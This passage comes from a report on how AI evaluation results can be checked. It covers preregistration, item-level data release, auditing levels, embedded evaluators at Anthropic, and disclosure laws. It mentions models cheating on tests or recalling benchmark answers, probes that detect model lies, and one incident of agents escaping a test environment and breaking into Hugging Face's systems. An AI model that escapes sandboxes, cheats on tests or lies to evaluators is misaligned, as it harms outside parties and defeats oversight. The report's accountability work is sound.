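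They registered their own experiment in March 2026 and ran it on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had misled the previous model failed to mislead the new one. With only seven cases, the true failure rate for such setups could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The food-diary result is also weaker than it looks. A setup counted as misleading if it gave the false answer for at least 53 of 100 diaries, and a tossed coin would do that about 31% of the time. Some setups probably met this threshold by chance and then failed to meet it on the next model. Registration is still useful because it guards against lucky results as well as manipulated ones.

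Researchers already register some studies of AI evaluation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The paper lists its departures from that plan, but its methods section specifies only that the plan predates the preprint. A plan dated before data collection would be a stronger safeguard.

### Why AI tests are harder to register than trials

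A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a laboratory may keep changing a model until shortly before launch. The laboratory can therefore register a rule for choosing the version, as Heron's makers did. It could also register the measure and threshold months ahead, then the harness settings once the model is nearly ready. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes a two-part plan for ordinary statistical prediction, because having to choose the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive.

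Laboratories also have little time for registration. Carro and colleagues accept that PREP-Eval doesn't suit very short timelines or routine tests, and much of a system card fits that description. But routine tests are the easiest to register in a simpler way. A laboratory could write one standing entry for each benchmark, reuse it for every model, and record only what changes. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses registration to speed up its evaluations.

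It is harder to stop a laboratory from running the test first and registering afterwards. Researchers running a clinical trial need an ethics committee's approval and months to recruit patients, so many people know when it started. A laboratory can run 500 questions in an afternoon on its own computers. A time stamp proves that the plan existed on a given date, but not that nobody had already seen the results. Registering a plan for the next model doesn't help either, because a laboratory can test that model long before releasing it.

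An outside group could solve this by withholding the questions until the plan is public. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover most of the tests in a system card.

Laboratories may also want to keep an unreleased model secret. They could publish only the hash of an entry before testing and reveal the entry at launch, when anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed. Manifund's *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims* describes an early-stage project to make such commitments hard to alter. A laboratory could still publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that suits its results, unless it had to reveal every plan it had hashed.

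### Four levels of data release

| What the laboratory releases | What outsiders can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The table behind each figure | Whether the chart, caption and text agree | Very little, because plotting software already uses the table |
| Item-level results | Whether the score follows from the marks, and whether two models really differ | Formatting, and protecting secret questions |
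| Grader prompts and analysis code | Whether the laboratory graded and calculated as it described | Tidying the code, and revealing methods |
| Full transcripts | Whether the model solved a problem, cheated, refused or crashed | Reading them for dangerous, private or secret content |

If Anthropic had released the table behind the Mythos Preview honesty chart, with correctly labeled columns, readers could have confirmed that the caption was reversed. The table behind Anthropic's capability index would have shown whether Mythos Preview was 8 or 11 points ahead of Opus 4.6.

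With item-level results, anyone could have counted the attempts marked as cheating and might have caught the wrong cheating rate for Opus 4. With the grader's prompts and the model's answers, an outsider can regrade the test without paying to run the model again. Transcripts would help with the dispute over whether Mythos Preview remembered its SWE-bench answers, since readers could look for signs of recall that Anthropic's filter had missed.

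### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose a rival model, Egret, answers the same 500 questions as Heron and gets 340 right, or 68.0%. Heron leads by 4 points. If we know only the totals and treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the lead is 2.9 points and its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7. Because that interval includes zero, Heron may not really be better.

With item-level results, we can ignore the questions on which the models got the same mark. If b is the number that only Heron got right, c is the number that only Egret got right, and n is the total, then

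SE of the lead = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

| | Models fail on similar questions | Models fail on different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 325 | 270 |
| Only Heron right | 35 | 90 |
| Only Egret right | 15 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 125 | 70 |
| Standard error of the lead | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 1.3 to 6.7 points | −0.9 to 8.9 points |

The totals are the same in both columns, but only the left one shows a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. Real models often resemble the left column. METR (2026) notes that error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than those for single models, because the models' results are correlated.

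### What open data has turned up

METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons and links to both from the chart, as its *Time Horizon 1.1* shows. Outsiders have used them to check the results. One reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, got a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own. It also found that four reasonable trends fit past models equally well but give very different forecasts. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

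METR has found weaknesses in its calculations too. It estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here, t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's program penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing this mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Readers couldn't have found the penalty from the chart, but anyone with the code and data can measure its effect.

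The same analysis also found, counterintuitively, that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12 if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises its estimated success rate on long tasks.

Open data also helps settle arguments about leaked tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* used METR's repository to check 35 families of similar tasks and found that 21 contained public tasks or solutions. METR's own figure for its newer set is much lower, about 15% of tasks. Both could be right, because the first figure is for families, the second is for tasks, and they cover different versions of the set.

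METR then recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 task by task and traced most of the difference to four AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded on these tasks 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

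Shared formats allow similar checks across organisations. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard record for evaluation results and a public repository. The repository supplied most of the data for Reuel and colleagues' counts of missing settings. Each record lists who ran the test, the model tested and the settings used, and an optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for each item. Nobody can edit a record after the repository accepts it, so contributors file a correction or retraction and the old number remains visible.

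Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of test results, on three models and compared the scores item by item. On one benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia gave real answers and got some right. On another, the two runs used different questions despite identical instructions, because a software change had reordered the data. Average scores alone would not have revealed either cause.

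*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers to 160,000 items. Its creators looked for items on which strong models do no better than weak ones, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key, and found some in the widely used MMLU benchmark. They also examined a deduction test about which animals fear which. Models' results clustered by the animal in the correct answer, so some models may have been favouring "wolf" instead of reasoning. (The text gives 1,000 items for this test, but the counts in the accompanying table add up to 1,021.)

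### Objections to openness

If a laboratory publishes its test questions, they may end up in training data. The OpenEval paper suggests keeping some questions back, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication. A laboratory could also publish the result for each question without the question itself. A list with entries such as "item 317, right" is enough to recalculate a score or compare two models, but not to find faulty questions. Epoch AI had to review the problems in FrontierMath to discover that many were wrong.

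Numbered marks can also be released for tests on biological weapons, because they contain no biological information. Transcripts are riskier to release because a model's answers could help an attacker. An independent reviewer can read them and sign an attestation, but the public then has to trust the reviewer, and no form of public release solves this problem.

Privacy is a smaller problem, because most benchmarks contain no personal data. Some use real conversations or employees' past work, as Anthropic's CoBench does. Removing names helps, but the details of a long conversation can still identify someone. For these tests, a lab could publish the scores and a few invented examples, and show the originals only to an auditor.

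Even an organisation that sorts its data carefully can expose it by accident. METR (2026) disclosed in August that a bug in its public transcript viewer had made unpublished test data accessible, including some from sensitive models that shouldn't have been in that database. A security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. METR now keeps its public site separate from its internal systems, which is a sensible precaution for anyone releasing transcripts.

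Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold transcripts. METR treats models' hidden reasoning as sensitive, and a laboratory could remove it and publish only the answers, but readers would then lose some of the best evidence of cheating or recall. Anthropic could make a better compromise for its capability index by publishing its table of scores with the internal benchmarks numbered instead of named. Outsiders could then refit the index, change the anchor and leave out benchmarks. No similar compromise exists for a secret harness, because outsiders cannot repeat the test without it.

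Laboratories might also respond to scrutiny by publishing less. If readers treat Anthropic's logged corrections as proof of carelessness, a laboratory can most easily protect its reputation by writing a shorter card. METR has kept publishing its data despite public criticism, but it doesn't sell models. Critics can reduce the temptation by judging laboratories on error rates instead of the number of corrections. Even then, a laboratory could publish almost nothing unless its customers or the law required more.

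## Who can verify what is not published, and what does the law require?

An attestation about private transcripts or test questions is only as reliable as the audit behind it, so readers need to know how much the auditor saw and whether the laboratory could influence the result.

### Checking a score behind closed doors

Suppose Heron's makers want to show that its score of 72.0% is right without releasing the 500 chemistry questions. An auditor would start with the raw log, which records Heron's answer and mark for every question. Counting the marks takes seconds and shows whether the grader marked 360 answers correct.

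Some of those marks could be wrong, so the auditor also regrades a random sample of the answers. If k of the n marks are wrong, the chance that a sample of m answers includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Ten wrong marks in Heron's favour would raise its score by two points. A sample of 50 answers would include at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, and a sample of 150 would do so about 97% of the time. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a laboratory that knew about the bad marks could avoid them.

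Rerunning the model on some of the questions is a less precise check, because Heron's answers vary by chance. It mainly helps show whether the log came from the model the laboratory named. If the log came from the weaker February checkpoint, the released model would probably score noticeably higher in the rerun than in the log.

The auditor then traces each published claim back to the log. This would have caught the 74.0% in Heron's risk report. The laboratory's computing job records are also worth checking, because they could show that it ran the test four times and reported the best score.

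The attestation could be short:

> We received Heron's answers and marks for all 500 questions and counted 360 correct, or 72.0%. We regraded 150 randomly chosen answers and agreed with every mark. We reran 50 questions on the released model and saw no sign that the answers we received came from another version. We did not check whether the laboratory had run the test before. The laboratory removed one sample question from this statement, which does not affect our conclusion. It paid us a fixed fee agreed in advance.

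STREAM accepts attestations for sensitive details, but one that doesn't state what the auditor left unchecked could make readers trust a score too much.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Feasible now? |
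|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

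Under this proposal, auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They choose their own measures, and the company can correct factual errors before publication. The board receives the full report, while the public may get a redacted one. Each conclusion comes with conditions and lapses when those conditions no longer hold. An attestation about Heron's score, for example, would lapse if Heron's makers changed the model.

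An auditor could catch most known errors in system cards without providing a high level of assurance. Nobody seems to have been hiding the 19% cheating rate for Opus 4, so an auditor who recalculated it from the logs would have found the mistake. Ruling out invented logs would require AAL-4 assurance, which nobody can yet provide.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They point out that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a laboratory and an evaluator could disagree about what is sufficient.

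Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its output. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they have full access, including the ability to retrain it. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to rerun a test that goes wrong.

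### What does an auditor need most?

Laboratories resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether other resources could substitute for this access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how many of the model's internal layers each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

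| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
| Detecting when a developer passes off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals |
| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | Access to one internal layer |

In the first task, access to more of the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by up to 0.10. In the second task, a probe given only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however much data it had.

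The lie-detection score is the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

These results didn't carry over well to new situations. With full access and the most data, probes scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other types, and extra data sometimes made them worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lie detector that works well on one test will work on another.

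A benchmark score is an average of results from a model's outputs, much like the gap between two groups. To check one, an auditor probably needs complete logs and a computing budget more than access to the model's internals. Catching a laboratory that swapped in another model's answers looks more like the second task, where that access was essential. The analogy is loose because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. The paper's contour charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance.

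### The survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

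For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its conversations with staff, and some internal monitoring results.

| Question | What METR could establish |
|---|---|
| Did all 16 think replacement was unlikely? | No. Eleven did at first and four more did after Anthropic followed up, but one never gave a direct answer |
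| Did the follow-up put pressure on staff? | METR saw no reason to think so, but it had only summaries |
| Was the wording neutral? | No. The survey described itself as a main input for "ruling out" the higher risk level, or ruling it in, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" |
| How unlikely did staff think it was? | Unknown, because the lowest option was "<50% chance" |
| Were their judgements accurate? | Unknown, and METR's earlier research on such surveys gave it reason for doubt |

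Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) described this as counting a missing answer as a negative one. The system card had disclosed that five people first gave other answers, but Anthropic revealed only in private correspondence that one of them never gave a direct answer. METR then wrote an updated review, assuming Anthropic would correct the sentence.

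The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely". Anthropic could then have reported the same result, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. An attestation that recorded only METR's agreement would have hidden its view that the report's evidence was inadequate, so a good attestation should rate the evidence and the conclusion separately.

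The review ran from 6 March to 8 May. During that time, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover.

### Embedded evaluators and redactions

Embedded evaluators work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop and question the staff. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

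A month later, Anthropic added METR to the arrangement (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

METR had already spent the late summer studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the company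 has crossed it.

METR had scores for unreleased models, so it went further than any outsider could with the published charts. But it didn't replicate the scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to run the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic had scored a benchmark wrongly, METR's trend could include the error.

Private access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR used one of the indicators in the private report to calculate a figure of 1.97, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. It suggested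 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The main dispute has been over how much of this evidence METR may publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire February review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. By October it had given up the veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it could still require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Even without a veto in place, readers saw less of the important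 evidence than in February, probably because METR was now studying more sensitive material.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

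Redactions cause less trouble when a report says whether they affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Every attestation should include a similar statement, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides an employee's name or the main evidence.

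Some outside reviews have far less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. That is 18 person-days, compared with roughly 140 for METR's study of Anthropic. Goyal and colleagues report that they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public.

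### Who pays, and who chooses the auditor?

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also agreed to co-invest in a centre for designing products based on Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates.

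Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still have a conflict of interest. Its findings may be right, but a favourable attestation from Accenture would be weaker evidence than the same attestation from a group with no commercial interest.

METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research, though it accepted free use of the models, mostly for data analysis. It can afford to work without a fee because of its donors, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator funded by donations still needs access, which a laboratory can refuse. Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the assessment, and any evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory.

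Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of US public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

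Laboratories usually choose their own auditors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not done so for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should next time. Having the trust appoint the auditor would be a modest improvement, even if Anthropic still paid, and would need no new law.

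### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board rather than to the managers whose work they review. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that AI laboratories should consider having one too, because outside reviews mostly cover particular models and seldom the company's wider controls.

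Audits can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite a major release about every 110 days. At that rate, a laboratory that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. Governance changes more slowly, so auditing it annually may be enough.

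A laboratory could use its own staff for an audit, hire an outside firm, or have an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. The third option lets the laboratory keep its most sensitive material in-house while outsiders examine the rest.

An internal auditor's main advantage in checking a system card's numbers is timing. An auditor with the raw results could recalculate the safety scores before launch, when errors are easy to correct. An internal auditor can also read material that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish. But the findings go to the board, and the public sees them only if the company releases them, so internal audit is better at preventing errors than at convincing sceptics.

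### Duties to publish and duties to be accurate

A law can require a laboratory to publish test results, punish false statements, or do both. Even a law that requires publication may not make the laboratory liable for every wrong number. The main laws combine these duties differently.

| Law | Must publish | Must give the government | Accuracy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and critical incidents | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
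| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Penalties for false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model report, and serious incidents | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

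California's law took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the required report. Because summaries are enough, a developer can comply without giving the number of test items, the evaluation harness or error bars.

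The ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A wrong score on a web research test would normally fall outside the ban, though general laws against deceptive advertising might apply. Anthropic's claim that it had red-teamed its full monitoring system is closer to what the ban covers, because it concerned how the company manages a serious risk. But Anthropic corrected the claim within three days, which would help it argue that it acted in good faith.

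Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, much as METR compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties. Like the FDA's unused fines for missing trial results, they will matter only if companies expect to pay them. Courts don't seem to have decided yet what counts as materially false in a system card. The duty to report incidents has already proved narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that it didn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or certain catastrophic risks, and model behaviour during an evaluation can fall outside it.

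New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU relies more on companies reporting to regulators than on publication. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only a summary. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Charnock and colleagues explain that it calls for giving these evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. The code doesn't require an outside audit of the whole company. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories must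 make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately, and that an internal auditor could fill this role.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It could therefore require an independent check, whereas METR and Accenture work at Anthropic by invitation. A company can be fined for giving the regulator misleading answers, but those fines don't directly cover every number in a public system card.

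The United States has no equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, so it doesn't yet require anyone to publish results or ensure they are accurate. Goyal and colleagues report that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of the leading AI companies, which California and New York do not require.
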